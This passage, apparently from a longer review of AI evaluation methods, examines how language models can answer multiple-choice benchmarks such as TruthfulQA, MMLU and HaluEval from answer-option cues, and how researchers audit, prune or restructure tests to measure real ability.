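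The argument mostly fails for trick questions. They are hard because the solver has to notice something in the question, such as an ambiguity or an unstated condition. A model that never saw the question cannot have noticed it there. If the model still picks the right option, it may have recognised a well-known puzzle or inferred the trap from the options, and the question was not meant to test either of these. ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA consist mostly of ordinary exam questions, so they provide little evidence about trick questions.

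It is also hard to separate good strategies from bad ones. In both the tree and car engine examples, the model looked for a property that three options shared and the fourth lacked. The only difference is that renewability was the subject of the hidden question and kitchens were not, which the model could not have known for certain in either case. The number of traces that count as shallow therefore depends partly on information that the researchers had and the model lacked.

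*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks whether models can answer an item through a shortcut rather than by inferring the hidden question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and the program takes a majority vote. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if the models choose correctly but guess a different question from the real one. GPT-5 judges whether the guessed and real questions match, and it agreed with human judgments 82% of the time.

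The rule greatly changes the results for some tests. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the models chose correctly without the question on 83% of items, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. The share counted as shortcuts was 12% for MMLU and 31% for HellaSwag.

These percentages depend heavily on the definition of a shortcut. The models guess the question after choosing an answer, so a correct guess does not prove that they used the question to choose. A model could pick an option for its style and then work out the question, and the item would count as sound. The 6% is therefore not an upper limit on how many TruthfulQA items have usable cues. Memorized items could also count as sound, and *BenchMarker* found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online. The test also errs in the other direction. It counts a model as having used a shortcut if the model picks the only true statement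 but guesses the wrong question, or if it was just lucky.

In the same work, ten models also answered the items from 12 benchmarks with the questions visible, and averaged 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without. The equal scores suggest that the models did not rely on the shortcuts, unless the items with shortcuts were also harder. Removing the shortcut items did not change the models' ranking, but neither did removing the same number of random items, so the unchanged ranking is weak evidence that the shortcuts didn't matter.

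### From the options alone to the whole item

A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has it. Hiding the question puts the model in an unusual situation, and the prompt in the 2025 study openly encouraged it to guess. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to training a person on examples that lack the relevant context. That person has to learn to cheat, but someone given complete examples may still learn to do the task properly.

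Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into an easy set, which their classifier had labelled correctly from the second sentence alone, and a hard set, which it had labelled incorrectly. Three models that saw both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the easy set of the larger dataset and 69% to 73% on the hard one. This gap is not enough to conclude, as Gururangan and colleagues did, that the models relied heavily on the cues. The classifier got every hard example wrong, so the models must have been doing something else there, and they may have been doing it on the easy set as well.

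Balepur and colleagues also read the traces that their three models wrote for the same items with the question visible. The models still recalled facts, ruled out options and noted patterns, but they no longer guessed at the question. They made some shallow remarks, such as that a turtle could not move as fast as some of the options implied, but usually after they had worked out the answer.

Other evidence is less favourable to the models. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* describes an automatic test that swaps the first sentence of a pair for a random one from the same dataset. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that reads both should change its answer. As GPT-3 received more solved examples in its prompt, it became more accurate on the normal test but less attentive to the input, changing its answer less often after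 a swap.

It is tempting to subtract choices-only accuracy from full accuracy and call the difference real ability. Balepur and Rudinger warn against this, because the subtraction assumes that a model ignores the question whenever it could have managed without it. The two scores do set some limits, though. Let *F* be the accuracy with the question and *C* the accuracy without it. Let *a* be the share of items that the model gets right both ways, *b* the share that it gets right only with the question, and *c* the share that it gets right only without. Then

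*F* = *a* + *b*, *C* = *a* + *c*, and so *F* − *C* = *b* − *c*.

The share of items a model gets right only with the question is at least as large as the gap between its scores with and without the question, because any items it gets right only without the question narrow that gap. Suppose a model scores 90% with the question and 55% without it. It then needed the question for at least 35% of the items. It got between 45% and 55% right both ways, since the two scores add up to 145% and the lower one is 55%. It could have answered those items from the options alone, but the scores cannot show whether it did so when it also had the question.

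Even the 55% could understate how much models use cues. Some cues, such as an option that repeats a word from the question, work only when the question is visible. A different prompt or extra training might also raise accuracy from the options alone, as Chandak and colleagues' training did on MMLU-Pro.

A small gap between the scores with and without the question is even harder to interpret. On SuperGPQA without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same either way. They may have been choosing by the options both times, but a model that scores 30% both ways could also have got a completely different 30% of the items right each time. Only an item-by-item comparison could distinguish the two cases. With reasoning, the gap for these three models widened noticeably, so they were then getting at least some answers that they could not get from the options alone.

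## Answer wording that gives away the truth in TruthfulQA

Language models learn by predicting what people write. If people often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model may learn to repeat it, whether or not it is true. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans call false answers learned this way imitative falsehoods, and they wrote the questions in *TruthfulQA* to provoke them. They began with questions that some people get wrong, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used this experience to write 380 more, which they did not test. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics.

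In the original test, models write their own answers and people judge whether they are true. "I have no comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions. The best model result in 2021 was 58%, from GPT-3 with instructions to avoid common myths and to decline unless it was completely certain. With an ordinary prompt, it scored 20%. Most of the improvement came from answers that gave no useful information, since the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

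### Why the dull answer is usually right

Many TruthfulQA questions are about a colourful popular belief, where the truth is that nothing much happens or that the thing in question doesn't exist. For example, superstition holds that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but in reality you just get broken glass. A true answer can therefore be dull even when it surprises people who hold the belief.

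The choice of questions is also a cue. Lin and colleagues looked for questions with a false popular answer, so a model that recognises the test can reject whatever people commonly believe. On an open question, this rules out China as the birthplace of fortune cookies, for example, but doesn't supply the right country. On a multiple-choice question, not having the right answer hardly matters, because the wrong options are mostly versions of the popular belief and the model only has to avoid them.

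Lin and colleagues also wrote matched control questions, changing one to three words of an original, to test whether the phrasing of their questions, rather than the misconceptions, had caused the false answers. Phrasing was probably not the main cause, because larger models generally did worse than smaller ones on the originals but better on the controls. The controls are less good at catching a solver that denies everything. "What can broomsticks be used for?" became "What can mops be used for?", which such a solver would get wrong because the obvious answer is right. But it would still be right when "Can people turn into pillars of salt?" became "Can people turn into trees?", since the answer to both is no.

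### Solving the multiple-choice version without the questions

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which each question typically has one true option and four or five false ones. The options come from the reference answers that Lin and colleagues wrote to help people mark free responses. These included many variants of the same answer so that a marker could match whatever a model wrote. The variants did little harm under the original scoring method, which calculates the probability a model assigns to each option separately and takes the most probable as its choice. Later testers often showed models all the options at once, which lets a model compare them.

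In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (who posts as TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja examined 256 TruthfulQA questions and found two methods for choosing the correct answer without reading the question.

The first method uses logic to eliminate options. "Can water be turned into wine?" has four options: no, it can't; yes, miracles allow it; yes, Jesus did it; and yes, it can. If miracles allow it or Jesus did it, then it can be done, so neither of those options can be the only correct one. That leaves a plain yes and a plain no. The method also eliminates options that mean the same thing, such as "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" in a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon".

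The second method is to pick the odd one out. One question is about what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. In five of the options, you fall in, drown, die or fall in love with yourself. The sixth option, that nothing happens, is correct.

To combine the methods, a solver applies each one separately, counts how many options it leaves and guesses from the smaller set.

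| Method, with the question hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Eliminating options that imply others | 49.2% |
| Always picking the odd one out | 73% |
| Both methods combined, in theory | 79.6% |
| Both methods combined, as implemented | 66.6% |

The theoretical figures depend on labels that Turner assigned by hand. After publication, Turner acknowledged a logical error in the labels for the elimination method but did not relabel the questions, so the 49.2% is probably slightly too high, and the 79.6% may be too. The 66.6% is firmer evidence because it comes from a working program. The program asked Gemini 1.5 Pro which options implied others and which stood out, then guessed from the smaller set, without giving Gemini the question. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 60% when OpenAI released it.

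### The two-option version

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) presents a new version that the benchmark's creators made after reading a draft of this criticism. It keeps the correct answer and pairs it with a single wrong one, chosen by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to have a similar format and length. With only two options, a model can't find the answer by picking the odd one out.

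Evans and colleagues also tested whether models had been using the shortcuts in the old version. If the extra options had helped, capable models should have scored higher with them, but nearly all the models did better on the two-option version. The old and new scores were also very highly correlated. The researchers concluded that models had probably not exploited the shortcuts to a significant extent, so past results were likely valid. They still recommended the new version in case future models exploit the shortcuts.

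This test could have missed moderate use of the shortcuts, because the new version has only two options and is easier to guess. A model that knows the answers to half the questions and guesses the rest will score about 61% on the old version and 75% on the new one. If it instead looks for the odd one out and gets 40% of the unknown questions right, its score on the old version rises to 70%, still below 75%. The old version would be easier only if the model got more than half of the unknown questions right with this shortcut. Always picking the odd one out would probably achieve that, so the comparison is still evidence against heavy use.

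The conclusion also applies only to models that have not seen solved examples. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA to be used without examples, and suspected that including them would make models look more truthful than they are. Turner and Kurzeja report that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95.5% on the old version with 256 solved questions in its prompt, while the best published score at the time was 80.8%. The model may have learned the shortcuts from the examples, or what kind of answer the benchmark counts as true, or both.

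The new version also has cues that give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the answer options alone, as they did for MMLU-Pro, and it chose correctly on 83% of the pairs it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. DeBERTa, a much smaller model, did about as well.

Style may not explain all of this, because many of the answers are complete statements that a model may know to be true, such as "Walt Disney's body was cremated after his death". Training may have taught Qwen3-4B to pick the statement it believed, or to recognise how true answers are usually worded. A short forum post, *How does an LLM explain it's unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, describes an informal experiment that suggests the second explanation. A language model labelled the answers without being told which were right, and much of its labelling was explained by the contrast between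 "nuanced" and "exaggerated" answers, and a reader can notice exaggeration without knowing the facts.

### An audit of six style features

A surface audit can separate style from knowledge, because its classifier is too simple to know any facts. Foad Namjoo and colleagues ran one on the two-option version in *Judging by the Cover*, published in September 2026. They used 790 pairs of answers, because 27 of the original questions have no selected wrong answer. For each answer, a program measures six features:

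- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it uses hedges, such as "probably" or "may"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability that the answer is true. Namjoo and colleagues tested the classifier on answers it had not trained on, always holding out both answers to a question together. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The 68.9% is not directly comparable with Qwen3-4B's 83%, because the classifier judged each answer on its own while Qwen3-4B chose between two.

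Negations provide most of the information about which answer is true. A negation opens 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. A solver could pick whichever answer opens with a negation, guess when both or neither do, and be right 59.5% of the time (50% plus half of the 19-point difference). The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the classifier's accuracy falls to 58.2%. Length matters much less, since true answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6.

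It is debatable whether this is a flaw in the wording. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often the natural reply to a question about a myth. Replacing "Nothing happens" with "The mirror breaks" would defeat the classifier, but a solver that had learned to reject superstitions would still choose the new answer, because the other option would still be about bad luck. Editing the answers therefore can't remove the part of the cue that comes from the selection of questions.

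Length is a far stronger cue in HaluEval, the benchmark of true and made-up answers. In its question-answering part, the true answers average 2.3 words and the made-up ones 11.2. The same six features label 94.4% of these answers correctly, but accuracy falls to 54.2% without word count, word length and vocabulary. Turner and Kurzeja had already found that a single rule, treating every answer longer than 27 characters as made up, is right 93.3% of the time. The cue is also present in HaluBench, where 10,000 of the 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval.

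PIQA, a test of practical common sense, doesn't have this problem. The six features predict the right answer there 50.2% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

Some researchers now run such audits on their own data. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of responses written at five levels from cold to warm. A classifier using seven surface features identified the correct level 43.1% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing, partly because warmer responses tended to be longer. The paper recommends requiring this kind of audit before accepting a dataset.

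### Removing the pairs that strengthen the cue

Namjoo and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, Audit-Prune, that removes question pairs until the classifier does little better than chance. It measures the classifier's success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 means the features carry no usable information, and 1 means they separate the answers perfectly. On the full set of 790 pairs, the classifier's AUC is 0.715.

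The algorithm gives each pair a score for how much it strengthens the cue. For feature *k*, let *d*ₖ be the value for the true answer minus the value for the false one, divided by the feature's standard deviation so that different features are comparable. Let *w*ₖ be the weight that the classifier gives the feature. The score is

*b* = Σ |*w*ₖ| × |*d*ₖ|,

where the sum includes only features for which the pair differs in the same direction as the average pair.

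Suppose the true answer is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot" and the false one says that you may develop arthritis. The negation adds to the score because it is in the true answer, where negations usually appear. The hedge "may" adds nothing because it is in the false answer, while hedges are slightly more common in true answers overall.

Audit-Prune removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier to the remaining pairs and recalculates all the scores. It repeats this until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53. Then it goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC above the limit. Refitting matters because removing pairs in the order of their initial scores never brought the AUC below 0.583.

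The result, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that the algorithm removed and then restored. The classifier is 52.2% accurate on it.

The pruning, which Namjoo and colleagues describe as broad, also changed the mix of topics. Every category still has at least one question, but the cleaned set keeps 78 of the 100 questions in the general misconceptions category and 14 of the 16 about misquotations, compared with 6 of the 22 about superstitions and 1 of the 10 about politics. Superstitions probably lost so many because the correct answer is so often that nothing happens. Being good at resisting superstitions therefore raises a model's score less on the cleaned set.

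Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on both versions to see whether the pruning changed which models look best. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some agreement is inevitable because the cleaned set is part of the full one, so random selections of 476 pairs give a fairer comparison. Their correlations with the full set averaged 0.961, and 8% of them were below 0.915. Pruning therefore disturbed the ranking somewhat more than random removal usually does, but not enough to show that some models had benefited more than others from style. The largest of the 14 models has 14 billion parameters, and several are versions of GPT-2 or similarly old, so the results may not apply to current leading models.

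### Whether models rely on the wording

Models do not always use the cues that an audit finds. On HaluEval's question-answering part, GPT-3.5 judged only 62.6% of the proposed answers correctly, even with the question and some background information. The length rule scores 93.3% from length alone, so GPT-3.5 would have done much better if it had relied on length.

The AUC of 0.528 for TruthfulQA-476 does not rule out cues that the six features don't measure, such as tone. Results on HellaSwag and its cleaned subset, GoldenSwag, suggest that this is a real concern. Models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when researchers simply prompt them with the options. But after Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

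Namjoo and colleagues provided the best evidence that TruthfulQA's wording can mislead models by reversing its cues. They had a language model write new questions about misconceptions and checked the answers against sources. In the 131 pairs they kept, the true answer is a short, positive statement, while the false one is longer and hedged, and opens with a negation. For example, the false answer to a question about detoxing begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

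They then trained a simple classifier on each of nine small models' internal representations of TruthfulQA's true and false answers, leaving the models themselves unchanged. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier was right on only 26.7% of the reversed pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had apparently learned to prefer the style of true answers. Training on TruthfulQA-476 instead raised this to 45.0%. Random subsets of the same size gave an average of 24.2%, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the improvement. The improvement was statistically significant for five of the nine models.

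Llama's 45.0% is still slightly below chance. The cleaned set may contain cues that the six features miss, or its false answers may be hard to interpret, since some are awkwardly worded to fit two negations and a hedge into a sentence that still asserts a myth. Training on the cleaned set made no significant difference to any of the nine on another 131 questions, which were about ordinary facts and had naturally worded answers.

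These results are for classifiers trained on TruthfulQA's labels. A chatbot tested without this training hasn't learned the benchmark's style directly, though it may have learned a similar pattern from the many web pages that debunk myths with a "No".

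## Tests that change when and how the options appear

A multiple-choice score combines what a model can work out with what it gets from the options. To separate the two, researchers keep each question and its right answer fixed and change only the options. They can hide the options, show them before or after the model has reasoned, or leave the right answer out of them.

Narun Raman, Taylor Lundy and Kevin Leyton-Brown tried all of these in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, with 27 models and 15 benchmarks covering exam subjects, common sense, mathematics, economics and programming. They used five formats:

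- the options without the question
- the question without the options, which makes it a free-response test
- the question and options together
- the question first, then the options once the model has reasoned
- the question and options, with "No other option is correct" in place of one option

If questions have *k* options, the last format substitutes a new option for the right answer in 1/*k* of them and for a wrong answer in the rest. A model that always picks the new option therefore does no better than guessing.

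Many exam questions make no sense without their options. After Raman and colleagues removed unfinished sentences and questions with phrases such as "which of the following", 62.81% of one large collection remained. They compared free-response and multiple-choice scores only on questions whose answers a program could mark, such as numbers and formulas.

### The exploitation score

Options raise a model's score even if it only uses them to guess. Let *A*_FT be its accuracy in free response and *A*_MC its accuracy with the options. If the model picks the right option whenever it could have answered freely, and guesses the rest, it will score *A*_FT + (1 − *A*_FT)/*k*. The exploitation score *E* is the amount by which its real score exceeds this:

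*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT(*k* − 1)/*k*

Suppose a model scores 80% with four options and 60% without them. Guessing on the other 40% of questions would add 10 points, for a total of 70%. The actual score is 10 points higher than free-response ability and guessing can explain, so *E* should be 0.10. The formula gives the same result: (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

"Exploitation" is a strong word for this, because *E* includes every benefit of having options. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia but knows that it isn't Sydney is more likely to answer correctly with options, and so is someone who notices an arithmetic mistake because their result isn't listed.

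Free-response accuracy also limits the score. With four options, *E* cannot exceed 0.75 × (1 − *A*_FT). OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% without options, so its *E* could be at most 0.17, whereas a model that scored 40% could reach 0.45. This partly explains why the three reasoning models with the highest *E* all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so the differences in *E* came mostly from their accuracy without options.

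### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw no options. o3 must be an exception, since it had less than 23 points left to gain. Guessing does not explain the difference, since nearly every model still did better with options after the scores were adjusted for guessing.

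Models may also do better with options because they work out a slightly wrong answer and pick the nearest option. This accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, but it was much more common in some small models without reasoning. Strict marking may also have widened the gap, because the marking program could have rejected correct free answers written in an unexpected form.

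The researchers conclude that multiple-choice scores are still a good guide to free-response ability if a model reasons before it sees the options and then picks a letter immediately. Most reasoning models can't do this, because they also reason after they see the options and can work backwards from them. The Qwen3 models can, because they can switch thinking off at that point. After a correction for what they could get from the options alone, the Qwen3 models gained more from seeing the options at the start than any non-reasoning model did.

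Picking a letter immediately also causes errors. Qwen2.5-32B answered correctly on its own and then picked the wrong option 67.5% of the time, compared with 0.78% for one of the Llama models. Raman and colleagues therefore counted a question as correct if the model was right at either stage.

Newer models also do much better when given options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 problems in atmospheric science. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with four options. When it had to write a program to calculate the answer, it scored 61.9%, even though any result within 20% of the reference counted as right. These figures give an *E* of 0.23. Some models calculated a wrong value and chose the nearest option, occasionally writing that their own result was not listed.

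Faulty answer keys explain part of this gap. Across six models, removing the faulty problems reduced the gap, corrected for guessing, from 20 to 39 points down to 12 to 27 points. Having to write a program also makes the task harder, but probably only slightly for the stronger models, whose program and prose scores on a related set were within about three points of each other.

### Harder options

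Test makers often try to prevent shortcuts by adding more wrong options and making them more plausible. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while MMLU has four. Raman and colleagues compared models' scores on the two tests with the questions hidden, using a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. On this scale, 40% with four options and 28% with ten both come to 0.2. Most non-reasoning models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU but still beat guessing, while two Mistral models scored higher. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models did on MMLU.

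Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, made multiple-choice questions harder without writing new options. They took several questions about the same passage, combined all the options into one list and had models match each question to its answer. Five questions with four options each produce a list of 20. A model that recognises the right answer should score as well as before, but one that relied on ruling out three weak alternatives now has many more to rule out.

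On the QuALITY reading test, this lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 3 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 24. When the extra options were unrelated to the passage, models did at least as well as on the original test, so the length of the list did not cause the drop.

The strongest models lost the least here, whereas in Raman and colleagues' study the largest models gained the most from options. These results may be compatible, because a combined list makes elimination harder but still lets a model check a listed answer against the question. Eltahir and colleagues also ran their models with thinking off or at its lowest setting, which limits how much they can work backwards from the options.

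### "None of the above"

An option such as "No other option is correct" removes the guarantee that the right answer is on the list. When Raman and colleagues added such an option to the test with hidden questions, the reasoning models' lead over other models fell from 12.63 points to 5.29. When the questions were visible, reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower if they reasoned before seeing the altered options than if they saw the original options from the start.

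The new option, "none of the above", was also a cue. With the questions hidden, reasoning models chose it 55.82% of the time and non-reasoning models 30.05%, although it was correct only 25% of the time. In their traces, the reasoning models often classified the item as a trick question and inferred that "none of the above" is a common answer to such questions.

Some models were more careful when they could see the question. When the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model chose the new option, it was right 85% of the time, but it chose that option in only 58% of the cases where the option was correct. QwQ-32B was right only 21% of the time when it chose the new option.

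Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, replaced a random option with "None of the above" in several popular benchmarks. The average score of 18 open models fell by about 12 points, from 70.8% to 58.5%. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most, almost 20 points, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost about 7. On a set of exam benchmarks, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss only slightly, from 5.6 points to 5.2.

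Most of this loss probably comes from questions whose right answer was replaced. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU and found that scores hardly changed when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option. When it replaced the right answer, scores fell by 30% to 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score, for example, fell by about a third, from 90.1% to 60.3%. If WiCkeD works the same way, a 12-point loss on a four-option test means the models lost points on about half of the questions whose right answer was replaced.

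People also find such questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. A lower score alone therefore doesn't show that a model relied on memory or cues, because rejecting every option may take more knowledge than recognising the right one.

Some tests replace the correct option with "none of the above", which is then always the right answer. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) argue in *None of the Others* that this separates reasoning from memory, because the wording of the correct option is no longer connected to the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU fell from 66% to 9%. A model guessing at random would score about 25%, so GPT-3.5 must have been avoiding the new option, perhaps because it is seldom right in ordinary exams. But a model that always chose "none of the above" would score 100% on this test without reading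 the questions.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same design with 68 medical questions and had a clinician confirm that no other option was right. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.65% to 83.82%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.88% to 42.65%. Reasoning models lost the least accuracy both in this study and in Sánchez Salido and colleagues' main English test.

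Habit clearly plays some part in how models answer questions with "None of the above". After Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on such questions, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Its average accuracy improved, so it had learned something useful, but it had also learned to pick the option more often.

### No right option at all

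In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with only wrong options and no way to decline. A typical item has the sum 0 + 0, the options 1 and 4, and an instruction to reply only with A or B. They counted how often a model objected or gave the correct answer anyway. GPT-4o scored 100% on a version with one right option. When both options were wrong, it hardly ever objected even with a warning, and never without one. It could plainly do the sums, so the test mainly measures whether a model will disobey an instruction about answer format.

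Eltahir and colleagues removed this conflict by telling models that they could answer "none". For two of every five questions, they deleted the right answer from the combined list of options. Seven of the eight open models still chose a wrong option for 87% to 100% of these questions, compared with 17% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When each question appeared separately with a printed "none of these" option, the rate ranged from 10% to 56% across all the models. But in this format, ten of the eleven models also declined more of the questions whose right answer was still listed.

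### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues avoid options with a method called answer matching. The tested model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the response means the same as a reference answer. The second model can do this without solving the problem, because it only has to recognise, for example, that "his horse is called Sunday" and "Sunday is the horse" are the same answer.

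They tested this on competition mathematics, where a program can reliably mark free-form answers. They measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| How the answer is marked | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares it with the reference | 0.98 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compares it with the reference | 0.97 |
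| DeepSeek-V3 judges it without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

When multiple choice and the program disagreed, 85% of the time multiple choice gave the model credit for a problem that it got wrong in free response. The true-or-false method and answer matching produced almost the same overall accuracy, about 50% and 52%, but often gave credit for different problems.

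On science and general exam questions, where no program can mark the answers, recent models used as markers agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by more than 20% without the options, and the ranking of models changed. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), however, six chatbots were less accurate on 150 news questions without options but kept the same ranking.

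Answer matching costs no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they are given options. They usually try to solve the problem first, and if their result isn't listed, they start again or go through the options one by one. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once. Trick questions often have more than one correct answer, which is also a problem because the reference would have to include all of them.

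### Options that clarify and options that mislead

Removing the options can change what a question means. The answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" could be a city, a country or a park, and the options would show which kind is expected. Without them, a model may give a true answer that doesn't match the reference answer. The accuracy gap between the two formats would then be partly due to ambiguity, even if the model hadn't exploited any cues in the options.

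This objection is serious for ordinary exam questions. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of theirs because they were too vague without options or had several correct answers, and the rest were mostly about science and mathematics. The objection is weaker for Raman and colleagues' comparison, because a question with a numerical answer is usually less ambiguous. The gap they found is therefore probably real, but it may be larger or smaller in other subjects.

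Replacing the right answer can cause a similar problem. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about the name for an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. If "None of the above" replaces the correct answer, "a fetus", it isn't clearly right, because "an embryo" is close enough. Elhady and colleagues used a classifier to find questions that have a best answer rather than a single correct one, about 20% of MMLU, and left them unchanged.

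Options can also lower scores. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out who believes what in stories where characters move objects and deceive each other. Removing the options raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1% but lowered Qwen3-8B's, with thinking off, from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues think reasoning models search for reasons to support the listed options instead of following the story.

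A simpler explanation may be that the study's usual limit of 2,048 tokens cut off some responses before the model reached an answer. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly that length. Options could have contributed by making the traces longer, as they did in Chandak and colleagues' tests.

Gong and colleagues also tried hiding the options until the model had finished reasoning. This helped on the stories about moved objects, but not on two tests with more open questions, such as why one child smiles at another. Such questions have many plausible answers, and a model that settles on one before seeing the options may not find it among them.

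In *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), seven AI systems answered questions about six medical cases, both in free response and with answer options. The pass or fail verdict differed between formats in 16 of the 42 comparisons. The system passed only in free response in ten of these, and only with options in the other six. Six of the ten came from a single case about the neck, so the study doesn't show that either format is easier in general. Each system answered each version only once, so some differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

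## Riddles and puzzles with the trick taken out

Riddles usually have no answer options, so researchers use matched control questions with the trick removed to test whether models respond to the puzzle format or to the trick itself. A model that works from the content should switch to the plain answer, while one that relies on the format or remembers the original will keep giving an unusual answer.

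### People and models on the same riddles

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and reworded part of each to make a matched control question. They put all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, with each question in a separate conversation, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also had 100 adults at Princeton University answer six questions each on paper, three genuine riddles and three altered ones.

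Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' answers and classified the reasoning behind them as literal or inventive. Inventive reasoning includes wordplay, double meanings, naming tricks and any other unusual reading. A person independently marked 240 of these answers, and the two sets of marks agreed closely.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
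| Correct answers, people | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Inventive reasoning, models | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| Inventive reasoning, people | 63.3% | 11.6% |

Across both kinds of question, the models got 67.9% right and the people 65.8%. A test that reported only this combined score would have shown almost no difference between the models and the people.

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they used inventive reasoning 90.8% of the time. This is over-activation, or giving a trick answer to a question that has no trick. People's mistakes on the genuine riddles were more varied. In 57.6% of them, the person read the riddle literally, and in the rest, the person looked for a trick but found the wrong one.

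The models responded somewhat to the content. Selectivity measures this as the rate of trick answers when there is a trick minus the rate when there isn't. If inventive reasoning counts as a trick answer, selectivity is 33 points for the models and about 52 for the people. A solver that looked only at the format would score zero. The models also had little room to be more inventive on the genuine riddles, because five of the 30 have correct answers that Fascendini and colleagues class as literal. For example, the answer to the riddle about who has eyes but no sight is a doll.

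Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept only one answer per question, but they used a more lenient answer key for their main results after finding that some altered riddles also had valid inventive answers. Changing the marking after seeing the answers can bias a study, but this change probably worked against the main finding, because it gave the models credit for some of their trick answers. The gap between the models' scores on genuine and altered riddles was larger under the original key.

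### Differences between models, and memory of the originals

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles | Genuine riddles recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
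| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

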